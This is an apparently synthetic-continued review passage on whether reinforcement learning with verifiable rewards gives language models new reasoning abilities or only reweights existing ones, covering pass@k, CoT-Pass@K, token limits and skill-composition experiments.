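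ProRL-1.5B-v1 also lost some questions because its answers vary less than the base model's. Of the 107 questions it lost outside mathematics, 26 came from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. A base model whose 2,048 answers vary widely will get the right name or date by luck more often than a more consistent model will.

Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, but this recovered only part of the lost coverage. This suggests that the narrowing is not only a lack of randomness in choosing tokens. A model can vary its wording a great deal and still follow the same approach every time, which helps explain the result. The ProRL model's average token entropy, for example, rose from 0.44 to 0.52 even as its final answers converged.

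### Would pure reweighting cause losses?

An appendix to *The Invisible Leash* contains a result that bears directly on the reweighting view. Suppose that, for one question, training multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor e^β, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. If the base model's chance of success was c, it becomes

e^β c / (1 − c + e^β c)

This is never smaller than c, so pass@k cannot fall at any k, and it can rise a great deal. With c = 0.0001 and e^β = 1,000, the chance of success rises from 0.01% to about 9%, and pass@256 rises from 2.5% to almost 100%. The question would count as expansion even though the base model could already have given every answer the trained model gives.

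Ideal reweighting therefore produces gains without losses, but real training produces more losses than gains. This is because real training uses only the answers that happen to be sampled, and because all questions share the same weights. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight answers includes a correct one in only about 8% of rounds. In the other rounds, that problem contributes nothing, while updates for easier problems change the shared weights and may make its correct solution even rarer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes the result as prompt-dependent forgetting and reports that it occurs on problems the base model solved only occasionally.

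### Are the gains real?

A question can land in the expansion group by chance. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, a run of 8,192 samples will include a success about 63% of the time. Two runs of the same model, with no training between them, would disagree about such a question nearly half the time, and half of those disagreements would look like gains. Chance adds about as many gains as losses, so it cannot explain why ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost 175 questions and gained 48, but it could account for a good part of the 48 gains.

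Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, checked for this by retesting. Yang compared 20 RL-trained models with their starting models, which already wrote long reasoning, using eight samples per problem. Reach was the trained model's score on problems the starting model got wrong all eight times, minus the starting model's score on problems the trained model got wrong all eight times. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang then examined 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and about five (3.5%) held up when the models tried again or when someone read the answers. All 20 models had trained on mathematics, so physics was a test of transfer for most of them, and gains might be larger closer to the training data.

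Some gains do look systematic. Wu and colleagues took solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and measured how predictable they were to the model before and after ProRL training. On OlympiadBench questions that only the ProRL-trained model solved, average perplexity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. On questions that neither model solved, it rose from 1.62 to 1.94. Luck in sampling would not explain why R1's solutions became more probable only on the newly solved questions.

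A recent result goes against the usual pattern. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to turn descriptions of what a program should do into formal specifications, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning. With 256 samples per problem, the SFT model solved 85.7% of problems and the RL model solved 96.3%. The RL model solved 33 problems that the SFT model missed, and missed only one that the SFT model solved. The two models' pass@k curves never crossed. With 8 samples per problem, the RL model solved 88.2%, more than the SFT model solved with 256.

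Expansion on that scale shows that reinforcement learning can add problems that a model solves within a practical number of samples. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the model could already produce those solutions with low probability. The gap between the two models narrowed from 13.0 to 10.6 points when the number of samples doubled from 128 to 256. If it kept narrowing by 2.4 points with each doubling, the SFT model would catch up at a little over 5,000 samples, which is fewer than Wu and colleagues drew for some of their mathematics problems.

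## Is pass@k a fair test of whether reasoning is new?

*The Flexibility Trap* (2026) gives the usual argument for pass@k. Reinforcement learning can only reward correct solutions that the model samples, so a high pass@k shows that training will have some to reward. This makes pass@k a sensible measure of what a model could learn next. It is less clearly a good test of whether a trained model reasons in new ways, and several researchers have objected to using it for that.

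### Right answers from wrong reasoning

When only the final answer is checked, a lucky guess counts as correct. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that picked numbers from that range at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries. Luck may therefore explain part of the base models' lead at large k, although Yue and colleagues found sound reasoning for most of the hard problems they checked by hand.

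*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of Qwen2.5-32B reaching correct answers by luck despite faulty reasoning. One AIME problem asks for the greatest number that is less than BD² for every rhombus ABCD with its corners on a certain hyperbola and its diagonals crossing at the origin. The answer is 480. The model wrongly assumes that the rhombus is a square, for which BD² would be 960. It then places a corner too far from the origin for the diagonal it has assumed, which halves the result to 480. On a problem about colouring the corners of an octagon, it counts 20, 40 and 46 colourings in three cases where the true numbers are 28, 56 and 22. Both sets add up to 106, so the final answer is right.

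To exclude such cases, Wen and colleagues proposed CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the working that a model writes before its answer. For each problem,

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

G is the number of sampled answers, and D is the number with both a correct final answer and sound reasoning. Ordinary pass@k uses the same formula but counts every correct final answer. If two of ten samples are correct, pass@3 is 53%. If only one of those two has sound reasoning, CoT-Pass@3 is 1 − 84/120, or 30%.

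Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RL-trained version, on five math benchmarks. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as the number of samples grew. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every K up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, whose problems were released after the base model's training cutoff.

The other three sets gave weaker results. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model also found sound solutions given enough attempts, perhaps because the problems were easy or had appeared in its pretraining data. On Minerva, reinforcement learning brought no improvement. The claim that the trained model leads at every K therefore rests on one pair of models and 60 problems.

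### Why a reward for answers can favour sound reasoning

The reward in RLVR ignores the reasoning, so it is not obvious why training should improve it. Wen and colleagues explain this with three probabilities. A share p of the model's answers have sound reasoning. Sound reasoning leads to a right answer with probability α, and unsound reasoning does so with a lower probability β. The average reward is then pα + (1 − p)β. In a large group, GRPO gives these average scores:

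sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose a fifth of the answers have sound reasoning, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1. The average reward is then 0.26 and σ is about 0.44, so answers with sound reasoning score +1.46 on average and those with unsound reasoning score −0.36. A right answer scores +1.69 even if its reasoning is unsound, but nine out of ten answers with unsound reasoning are wrong.

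This plausibly explains how RLVR improves reasoning even though no program checks it, but it also fits the reweighting view. Training can only reinforce sound reasoning that the model already samples, so if p is zero there is nothing to reinforce. Wen and colleagues note that the proof covers only the training problems. They also accept that α might not exceed β for some problems, for example when a false belief happens to lead to the right answer.

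When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 rose noticeably within the first 20 steps, or about 320 weight updates. This rapid improvement also suggests that the model could already reason soundly and that training made it do so more often.

In the published version of the paper, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) also tested the quality of the reasoning by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on the DAPO model's answers to its training problems. The resulting model nearly matched the DAPO model's pass@1 on both AIME sets. Answers from later in the reinforcement learning run generally made better training data than earlier ones, even when the later answers contained identifiable errors. This is good evidence that the DAPO model's typical reasoning is better than the base model's. Wen and colleagues also conclude that nobody could sample such reasoning directly from the base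 model. The experiment doesn't show that, because it didn't compare the DAPO model's answers with the best of a very large number of base-model answers.

### Can a language model grade the reasoning?

Wen and colleagues had too many answers to read by hand, so they used a language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to check them. They instructed it to look for missing steps and for mistakes in calculation, logic and concepts, and then to decide whether the reasoning was sound. It checked each answer three times. The researchers report results under three rules, which accept the reasoning if any, most or all of the checks pass it.

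When the judge wrongly rejects sound solutions, it can hurt the base model more than the trained model. Suppose the base model has one sound solution among its 1,024 answers to a problem and the trained model has a hundred. If the judge wrongly rejects 20% of sound solutions, the base model has a 20% chance of losing credit for the problem, while the trained model has practically none. Accepting an answer that passes any of three checks would cut the base model's risk to 0.8% if the checks were independent. But the same model does all three checks with the same instructions, so it may well repeat its mistakes. A judge that looks for missing steps could also reject short solutions that are otherwise correct.

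The automatic judge could also accept bad reasoning. This error would tend to help the base model, because it matters more when a model produces many lucky answers. To check whether the judge wrongly rejected good reasoning, Wen and colleagues read cases where a model had a few right answers but the judge accepted none of its reasoning. They report that they agreed with the judge, but they still list it as a key limitation.

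Programming needs no judge to screen out lucky guesses, because a guess is very unlikely to pass a set of tests. Yue and colleagues found that the pass@k curves cross in programming as they do in mathematics, so guessing cannot fully explain the crossing.

But the curves don't always cross in programming. Wen and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with the distilled model it started from on six versions of LiveCodeBench, with up to 1,024 samples per problem. AceReason was clearly ahead on most versions. A second model, Skywork-OR1, kept a lead on the newest version entirely because of medium and hard problems. AceReason had trained on programming as well as mathematics, which may have helped. Yet when Wu and colleagues tested AceReason over a wider range of subjects, it gained 28 questions and lost 56. So whether a trained model keeps its lead depends on the model and the subject,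 even when guessing is not a problem.

### When the model runs out of tokens

Every test also limits the length of an answer. A model that reaches the limit before finishing usually gets no credit, however good its work so far. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, so a model can gain many points just by learning to finish sooner.

Yang measured how much of the gain comes from this. *What Outcome RL Buys* splits the change in pass@1 between a starting model and its RL-trained version into three parts: finishing, reliability and reach. Finishing is about answering within the token limit, and reliability is about being right once finished. Leaving reach aside for the moment, a model's score is the share of answers it finishes multiplied by the share of finished answers that are right. The change in score then has two parts:

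finishing = change in the share finished × trained model's accuracy on finished answers

reliability = starting model's share finished × change in accuracy on finished answers

Suppose the starting model finishes 50% of its answers and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 30%. The trained model finishes 90% and gets 70% of those right, for a score of 63%. Of the 33-point gain, finishing more answers accounts for 40 × 0.7 = 28 points and greater reliability for 50 × 0.1 = 5. The split depends partly on the order of the calculation. If we multiply the increase in finishing by the starting model's accuracy instead, the two parts are 24 and 9.

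A model leaves a problem unsolved if it finishes all eight of its answers and gets every one wrong. To calculate reach, Yang adds up the trained model's success rates on the problems that the starting model left unsolved, subtracts the starting model's success rates on the problems that the trained model left unsolved, and divides by the total number of problems. The subtraction allows for luck in sampling. Suppose that, out of 300 problems, the trained model has a 50% success rate on four that the starting model left unsolved, and the starting model has a 25% success rate on four that the trained model left unsolved. Reach is then (4 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.25)/300, or about 0.3 percentage points. The full calculation has two other parts, and Yang excludes the problems that the starting model left unsolved from both so that no gain counts twice.

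### What the gains consist of

Yang applied this split to 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The main tests were 300 physics problems and MATH-500, with token limits from about 4,000 to 64,000. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, changes in how often models finished their answers made up 82% of the change in scores, counting gains and losses alike. The starting models finished only 12–65% of their physics answers at those limits. An unfinished answer usually gets no reward during training, so finishing in time is one of the first things training reinforces.

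The table shows the split for some models on physics, each at the limit it trained under. Changes are in percentage points, and rounding affects some totals.

| Trained model | Token limit | Answers finished, before → after | Finishing | Reliability | Reach | Total change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProRL v2 | 8,000 | 45% → 99% | +20.3 | −2.6 | 0.0 | +17.8 |
| JustRL-DeepSeek | 16,000 | 82% → 98% | +6.3 | +3.2 | −0.3 | +9.2 |
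| DeepMath | 24,000 | 94% → 99% | +2.5 | +5.2 | +0.7 | +8.4 |
| QuestA | 24,000 | 98% → 81% | −3.6 | +5.1 | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 24,000 | 98% → 97% | −0.9 | +4.7 | +1.3 | +5.2 |
| Polaris-1.7B | 48,000 | 99% → 90% | −2.7 | +2.3 | +0.3 | 0.0 |

On problems that both ProRL v2 and its starting model finish, ProRL v2 is 2.3 points more reliable. It appears less reliable overall because the additional problems it finishes are harder than the rest. Reliability also rose in all 16 models whose starting model already finished at least 93% of its answers, by 3.2 points on average, while the share of answers finished barely changed.

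A model that runs out of tokens before finishing might not know how to solve the problem, so Yang retested the starting models with a higher token limit. The test used problems on which the trained models had finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens. On new answers to these problems at that limit, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens. On problems selected the same way at 8,000 tokens, the trained models scored 65%, and the starting models rose from 38% to 59% with more tokens. The starting models' apparent lack of ability at tight limits was therefore mostly a shortage of tokens.

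Reach never added more than 2.1 points, and only five (3.5%) of the 144 physics wins that Yang checked held up. The starting model got 56 more tries in each of 121 cases and solved the problem in 87 of them. Another 22 wins disappeared when the models answered again, and nine came only from differences in how the answer was written, such as 0.000225 g versus 0.225 mg. The other three held up, and reading the remaining 23 cases confirmed two more.

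### Limits of the three-way split

The definition of reach leaves out some possible new abilities. If the starting model never solves a problem but fails to finish even one of its eight answers, any gain on that problem counts as finishing or reliability. In the 16 pairs where Yang measured this, such problems accounted for about a third of the gain for models trained under tight limits and a tenth for the others. Counting them as unsolved would raise ProRL v2's reach at its 8,000-token limit from about zero to 6.7 points, though no other model's reach would exceed 2 points. Extra tokens do not always help the starting models solve these problems. In 13 of the pairs, the trained models solved 72 of them, and the starting models solved only six of those 72 with 64,000 tokens.

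The trained models also had some firmer wins on harder problems. Yang tested the models on 671 physics problems without first removing those that were too difficult for an 8-billion-parameter model. QuestA and KnowRL, whose training prompts had included hints or partial solutions, had a combined 19 wins on 13 different problems. In each win, the trained model solved the problem in at least half of its tries, while the starting model finished all eight of its answers and got every one wrong. When the answers were read, 13 of the 19 wins held up, a much higher proportion than 3.5%, but these wins were selected more strictly and are still few.

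The study is a single-author preprint that relied mostly on language models to read the answers. Yang checked a random sample of the cases where the models had flagged a step in one answer as missing from another, and upheld only 19 of the 45 that could be decided. All the starting models already wrote long reasoning, mostly because of distillation, which had probably widened the range of problems they could solve. Reinforcement learning might add more to a plain pretrained model.

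The token limit matters in other studies too. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before and after GRPO, with 256 samples per problem and limits of only 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. At these lengths, a "newly solved" problem may be one that the trained model now finishes within the limit. On average over five sets, the trained model gained 5.4% of problems and lost 6.3%. But the sets vary greatly in size, and the percentages work out to 17 problems gained and 13 lost in total. Whether the model shows a net gain or a net loss therefore depends on whether one counts problems or averages over sets.

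Agents use tools over several rounds, so their scores can also depend on how many rounds they are allowed. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) proposes PASS@(k, T), the share of problems that an agent solves at least once in k attempts of at most T rounds each. When T is 0, this is ordinary pass@k. An agent can always stop early, so raising T can't lower the score. A comparison at one small T could therefore favour an agent that merely finishes in fewer rounds.

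### Gains and losses in one average

Even without lucky answers and token limits, a change in overall pass@k reflects both problems gained and problems lost. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a model could not solve in 256 samples before training. After training, the model could solve some of them, but it could no longer solve a larger number of other problems, so overall pass@256 fell.

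Some of those gains could again be luck in sampling, but a second experiment is more convincing. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's score on difficult benchmarks. It fell when they trained on easier problems or on the full set. Luck would affect both models equally in this comparison, so the gain is probably real. The results also suggest that training on easier problems causes much of the loss.

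*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* recommends sorting problems by how well the base model does on them before training, from easy to out of reach. In the paper's simplified setting, each problem has a right approach and a wrong one, and training can settle on the wrong one before the language model has sampled the right one.

### Can a more reliable model have a new mechanism?

Yang's results suggest that once models have enough tokens, most of the gain is in reliability. Training may still have given the more reliable model a new mechanism.

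In the earlier ten-step example, training raised the success rate for each step from 30% to 95%, and for the whole problem to 60%. It could have done this by strengthening the signals that favour the right step, or by building a check that detects a wrong step and makes the model try again. A perfect check that allowed eight tries per step would raise the success rate for each step to 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%, and for the whole problem to 55%. The two models would have very similar pass@k curves, but only the one with the check would have a new mechanism.

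Drawing more samples would not show whether training built a new mechanism or reweighted existing ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) estimated the success rates of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on each problem from 128 samples, then calculated pass@k from those rates alone. The calculated curves matched the measured ones almost exactly. This is expected when samples are independent, and it means that a pass@k curve contains no information beyond the success rates. The study nevertheless interprets large rises in pass@k as signs of new capabilities. The model may have new capabilities in the sense that it solves problems it practically never solved before, but the success rates do not show how it solves them.

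Measuring the variety of a model's answers has the same weakness. *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (2026) added random noise to a model's weights during reinforcement learning. This gave higher pass@k at large k than ordinary GRPO and more varied answers, including more distinct sequences of arithmetic operations. The paper concludes that the noise produced "genuinely new reasoning modes" and did more than reweight what pretraining had taught. But ordinary GRPO often makes answers less varied than the base model's, so training with noise could beat ordinary GRPO by preserving more of the base model's methods without adding new ones.

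Reading a model's answers shows more than counting the correct ones. Yang used language models to read the answers to 40 problems that a starting model solved in one to four of eight tries and the trained model solved more often. In 12 cases, the right and wrong answers differed only in form or grading. In another 26, the language models identified a step that decided the outcome, and in all 26 the starting model had written that step in at least one of its answers. In 17 of those 26, the starting model's wrong answers stated the step but did not carry it through.

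In 25 of the 26 cases, the starting model also had a right answer that used the step properly, which supports the reweighting view. Whatever mechanism the step requires was evidently already working some of the time. The text of the answers can't show why it works more often after training, because a stronger signal or a new check that the model never writes out could produce the same step.

Other experiments suggest that large gains often need no new mechanism. Yang cites work that reproduced much of the gain from reinforcement learning by sampling differently from the base model, without changing its weights. Morris and colleagues got about two thirds of the gain for one model by training 13 parameters. These results are better evidence about mechanisms than pass@k because the researchers controlled what could change inside the model. But part of the gain remains unexplained, and full training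 may work differently even for the part these methods reproduced.

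## Can reinforcement learning teach tasks the base model was never seen to solve?

There is a simple argument that reinforcement learning cannot teach such tasks. With GRPO, a model learns from a group of answers to the same problem only when those answers earn different rewards. If the reward is pass-or-fail, the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) call these zero-advantage groups in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, and point out that they are most likely to occur on the problems a model would have to learn to solve in order to expand its abilities.

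The argument holds for a problem that the model has no chance of solving. But a language model gives every token some probability, so it has some chance of writing any answer, unless the sampling settings rule out unlikely tokens. If it solves a problem once in a million tries, pass@128 is about 0.01%, and a test would almost certainly find no correct answers. Training samples far more answers than such a test. In the main experiment below, each step used 16 answers to each of 48 problems, or 768 in total. At one success in a million, the first correct answer would come after about 1,300 steps on average, and at one in 100,000, after about 130.

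Training can also raise the chance of solving a problem before any answer to it succeeds. One way is to practise on easier problems, since the model uses the same weights for every problem. Another is to give partial credit. Suppose a program has to pass ten tests, and a model writes eight programs, one of which passes four tests while the rest pass two each. Under a pass-or-fail reward, all eight score zero. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the best program scores +2.65. One correct program among seven failures would get the same score under a pass-or-fail reward, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

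### From no successes to nearly all

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested partial credit on DELTA, their collection of artificial programming problems. Some of the problems are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tapes they carry. They invented a small programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles, so neither could have appeared in pretraining data. A program consists mainly of pullers, which remove a colour from the front of the tape and select the next step based on that colour, and painters, which add a colour to the end. In the HAS family of puzzles, the program must accept tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

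The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 12,800 tries (128 per puzzle), so its average success rate was below about 0.02%, with 95% confidence. The researchers then trained the model on 742 other HAS puzzles with three reward schemes.

| Reward | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Full passes only | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Partial scores level off after about 100 steps, with almost no full passes |
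| Share of tests passed, then full passes only | Full passes stay below 1% for about 450 steps, then rise suddenly to nearly 100% |

This is one of the largest increases in the literature in the range of problems a model can solve, and the training used only a reward, without solutions from a stronger model. The result refutes the claim that reinforcement learning can only improve performance on problems the base model already solves within a practical number of samples.

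The model may have been learning during the long flat stretch. At a success rate of 0.1%, about 54% of steps would include at least one full pass, and GRPO gives a lone success in a group of 16 a score of +3.9. A success rate that grows by a constant factor also looks flat before it seems to jump. If it doubled every 50 steps, it would take 450 steps to go from 0.002% to 1%, and only about 280 more to reach 50%. When Sun and colleagues saved successful programs and added them to later groups for the same puzzle, the jump came earlier, although the model then improved more slowly. This suggests that a shortage of successes caused at least part of the delay.

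The researchers call the jump grokking, but this model was still failing its training problems during the flat stretch, whereas small transformers that grok have already fitted theirs by then.

It is harder to tell whether the model learned a new method. A program for HAS must track how much of the sequence it has found. Sun and colleagues compare the game's logic to finite-state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states, which Qwen's training data very probably covered. They also argue that solving puzzles with only two kinds of component takes unusual strategies. Pass rates would be the same whether the base model lacked such a strategy or had a suitable method but could not express it in an unfamiliar language.

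Another experiment used staged training instead of partial credit. The model trained on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families, and finally on HAS. After practice on REGEX puzzles, which ask for tapes that match a pattern, the model mastered HAS almost completely. After practice on COMPR puzzles, which treat the colours as binary digits and compare the resulting number with a threshold, its HAS score stayed low. The two families were about equally hard and used the same language, so the model must have gained more from REGEX than familiarity with the language. It probably gained skill at matching patterns, though training could have either built that skill or strengthened one from pretraining.

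Partial credit doesn't always work. On a harder family, PREPEND, the share of tests passed rose modestly and levelled off, but no program passed them all. Rewarding partly correct programs helps only if improving them leads towards a correct one, but a program can pass several tests with a method that will never pass the rest.

### How far the new skills extend

Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a polygon and report its position at a given time. The training set contained 1,000 problems of each of six types, such as a rotating container or added gravity. The base model could already solve a few problems, so the researchers rewarded only programs that passed every test. Success on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200. The table shows how the trained model did on other problems.

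| Test problems | Full passes |
| --- | --- |
| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy (one level harder) | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Under 10% |
| Two trained features combined, such as gravity in a moving container | 60–70% |
| Special starting conditions, such as a path that repeats exactly | Near zero |

The model scored near zero on the combinations before training and never practised them. Sun and colleagues think it failed in the last row because those problems need a qualitatively different solution. But a fully correct simulator might be expected to handle a ball that bounces straight up and down, so the failures may also mean that the learned programs were less general than their other scores suggest.

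The group's earlier work on mathematics gave a less favourable result for combining skills. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models on problems from 40 templates. The models improved notably on harder versions of the training problems, but much less on problems that combined two separately trained skills, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials after training on greatest common divisors of whole numbers and on roots of polynomials. They improved little or not at all on problems that called for abandoning the trained approach. In one example, the training problems are suited to counting words case by case, but the test problem is best solved by counting too many and subtracting the excess.

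Sun and colleagues suggest that combining skills is easier in programming because a model can merge two pieces of code, whereas mathematics may require a new line of reasoning. Another proposed explanation is that the models in *OMEGA* never earned a reward for combining skills. This cannot fully explain the difference, because the bouncing-ball model did not train on combined problems either.

### Teachers and longer training

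If a model needs some successes to learn from, a teacher can supply them. Cai and colleagues did this in three rounds. In each round, they sampled up to 256 answers per problem and chose 10 problems that the model solved only after more than 32 tries and 10 that it did not solve in 256. They then fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to these problems and trained it with GRPO on a larger set.

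Across five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. A few dozen worked solutions cannot cover much mathematics, so most of the improvement probably came from how the teacher solved the problems. The researchers asked for solutions that explored several approaches and included checks, which could easily help a model on problems it had not been trained on.

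The result shows that, after a small amount of outside help, reinforcement learning can expand the range of tasks a model can solve. It is weak evidence that reinforcement learning finds new methods by itself, since the model copied the first examples from a teacher. It also doesn't show that the model formed new structure, because a model may need only a few examples to start using abilities it already has.

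Longer training may also teach a model new tasks. According to Sun and colleagues, ProRL showed that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve more problems where its base model does badly, specifically two-dimensional letter puzzles. They add that such evidence often comes from large, mixed training sets, which make it hard to tell how the model found a new strategy. When Wu and colleagues tested ProRL models on a wide range of questions, they found more questions that only the base model could solve than questions that only the ProRL models could, though the ProRL models kept a lead on some puzzles.

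### Teaching a model to combine functions

A model might also gain new abilities by combining old ones. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels or sorting the characters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function separately through rejection fine-tuning (RFT), which is SFT on a model's own correct answers. The model saw the definitions when it generated these answers but not when it trained on them, so it had to memorize what each function name meant. In a second stage, it trained on single functions or on pairs such as func_2(func_16(x), 3), writing out its working before each answer. The tests used functions left out of this second stage. The table gives percent accuracy by the number of nested functions.

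| Second stage | One | Two | Three | Four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RL on single functions | About 90 | Under 25 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| RFT on pairs | – | 15 | At most 2.6 | – |
| RL on pairs | – | 64 | 27 | About 15 |

Reinforcement learning on pairs taught the model to handle new pairs and, to some extent, longer chains. On problems with five functions, a model trained on both single functions and pairs scored about 4 points higher than the first-stage model with one sample, and about 25 points higher with about a thousand. On problems with one or two functions, its lead shrank with more samples, as Yue and colleagues had found on ordinary benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning looked unproductive on those benchmarks because base models could already solve most of the problems.

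A trained model's lead over the base model can grow with the number of samples even when the base model is able to solve the problem. If the trained model solves a problem in 1% of attempts and the base model in 0.001%, the gap between their chances of solving it at least once widens from about 1 point with one sample to about 99 points with a thousand. The base model would still solve it eventually.

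The first-stage model also solved many of the pairs when given enough samples. It could already sometimes combine two functions, so reinforcement learning had successes to reward. The model had not shown that it could combine functions reliably or handle long chains.

The errors suggest that reinforcement learning may instead have removed a habit of stopping after one function. Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify answers to problems with three functions. Before reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, more than half of the answers ignored the nesting, for instance by applying one function and stopping. Afterwards none did, and the most common failure was a mistake in carrying out a single function. Llama's pretraining data included a great deal of code, some of it with nested function calls. Its later training on about 116,000 answers that each used one function may have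 given it the habit of stopping early. Testing the original Llama on nested functions with the definitions in the prompt would help settle this.

The skill carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks solved 17% of Countdown problems with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to 20%, and adding pairs of string functions raised it to 35%, without any reinforcement learning on Countdown. When the model hadn't learned the basics of Countdown, it failed completely. The training therefore taught the model something more general than how to nest these particular functions. This could be a method for combining skills or a tendency to keep going after the first step.

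### Why another study found the opposite

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found that reinforcement learning did not teach a model to combine skills from scratch. They used arithmetic modulo 11 and gave each number from 0 to 10 an arbitrary label. In an evaluation problem, the model starts from a given number and applies a series of operations. In an inversion problem, it gets the result and has to find the starting number.

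A composed problem combined several separate skills, with each part needing the answer to the one before. All the models learned the skills through SFT, and some also saw two-part problems. All then went through reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. The models that had seen two-part problems improved substantially, while the others did not improve.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues say their result is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The two studies' designs differ in several ways that could explain the tension.

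| | Yuan and colleagues | Krishnamurthy and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained with LoRA |
| SFT data | About 116,000 of the model's own answers, 2 epochs | 2,048 answers in a set format, 20 epochs |
| RL problems | 50,000, with two functions | 1,024, with three to five parts |
| Answers per problem | 16 | 8 |
| Sampling temperature in RL | 1.0 | 0.7 |
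| Penalty for moving away from the starting model | None | Yes |

The most important difference is probably the length of the chains on which reinforcement learning began. Llama started on pairs, which it could sometimes solve, and then improved on longer chains. Qwen started on chains of three to five parts. If it had no experience of joining even two parts, it would rarely have produced a sound solution that training could reward. A smaller model, fewer samples, a lower temperature and 20 passes through answers in a fixed format would all have made such solutions rarer.

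Nested function calls are also common in code, whereas the instruction to name one relabelled answer and use it in the next part is less familiar. Llama may have learned enough in pretraining to produce its first successful combinations, while Qwen needed SFT to do so. If so, the experiments largely agree. Reinforcement learning extended an ability to combine two things to combining more, and neither experiment shows it creating that ability in the first place. Training Qwen on two-part problems without showing it any solutions would test this directly.

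A lack of reward signal did not hold Qwen back. There are only eleven possible answers, so guessing is right about 9% of the time, and more than half of all groups of eight guesses include a success. GRPO would then have rewards to compare, but they would reflect luck. The main experiment in *Select and Improve* shows how little a model learns from such rewards. The researchers taught models to reason forwards from the start of a problem, backwards from the end, or either way at random, then trained them with reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps. The table gives percent accuracy before and after this training.

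| Reasoning taught in SFT | Evaluation problems | Inversion problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward only | 97.1 → 99.3 | 10.7 → 11.0 |
| Backward only | 11.9 → 11.6 | 38.9 → 96.0 |
| Either, at random | 64.3 → 97.1 | 27.1 → 94.1 |

Models given only the wrong method for a type of problem scored at about chance and did not improve. The model given both methods learned to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. This is a very pure case of reweighting, because SFT had supplied both methods and reinforcement learning only changed when the model used them.

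Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this selection the main source of improvement, but in their results better execution also accounts for a large part of it. When they used reinforcement learning on problems of two to five steps, the model learned to select the right method but didn't get better at carrying it out, and its overall score on longer problems rose from 47.0% to 60.0%. Training on the longer problems raised that score to 95.7%. The backward-only model had no choice of method, yet its score on inversion problems more than doubled.

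Other studies find that training on combined tasks helps models solve larger combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. On problems with three parts, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% after training on pairs and 40.3% after training on the original single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them.

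The structure of a combination matters as well as its size. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented each solution to a Countdown problem as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models solved problems with more numbers than they had trained on and used tree shapes they had not seen. They mastered shallow, balanced trees first and still struggled with trees that had most of their steps on the right. If the models had learned a fully general way to combine calculations, we would expect the shape to matter less.

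### Merging several steps into one

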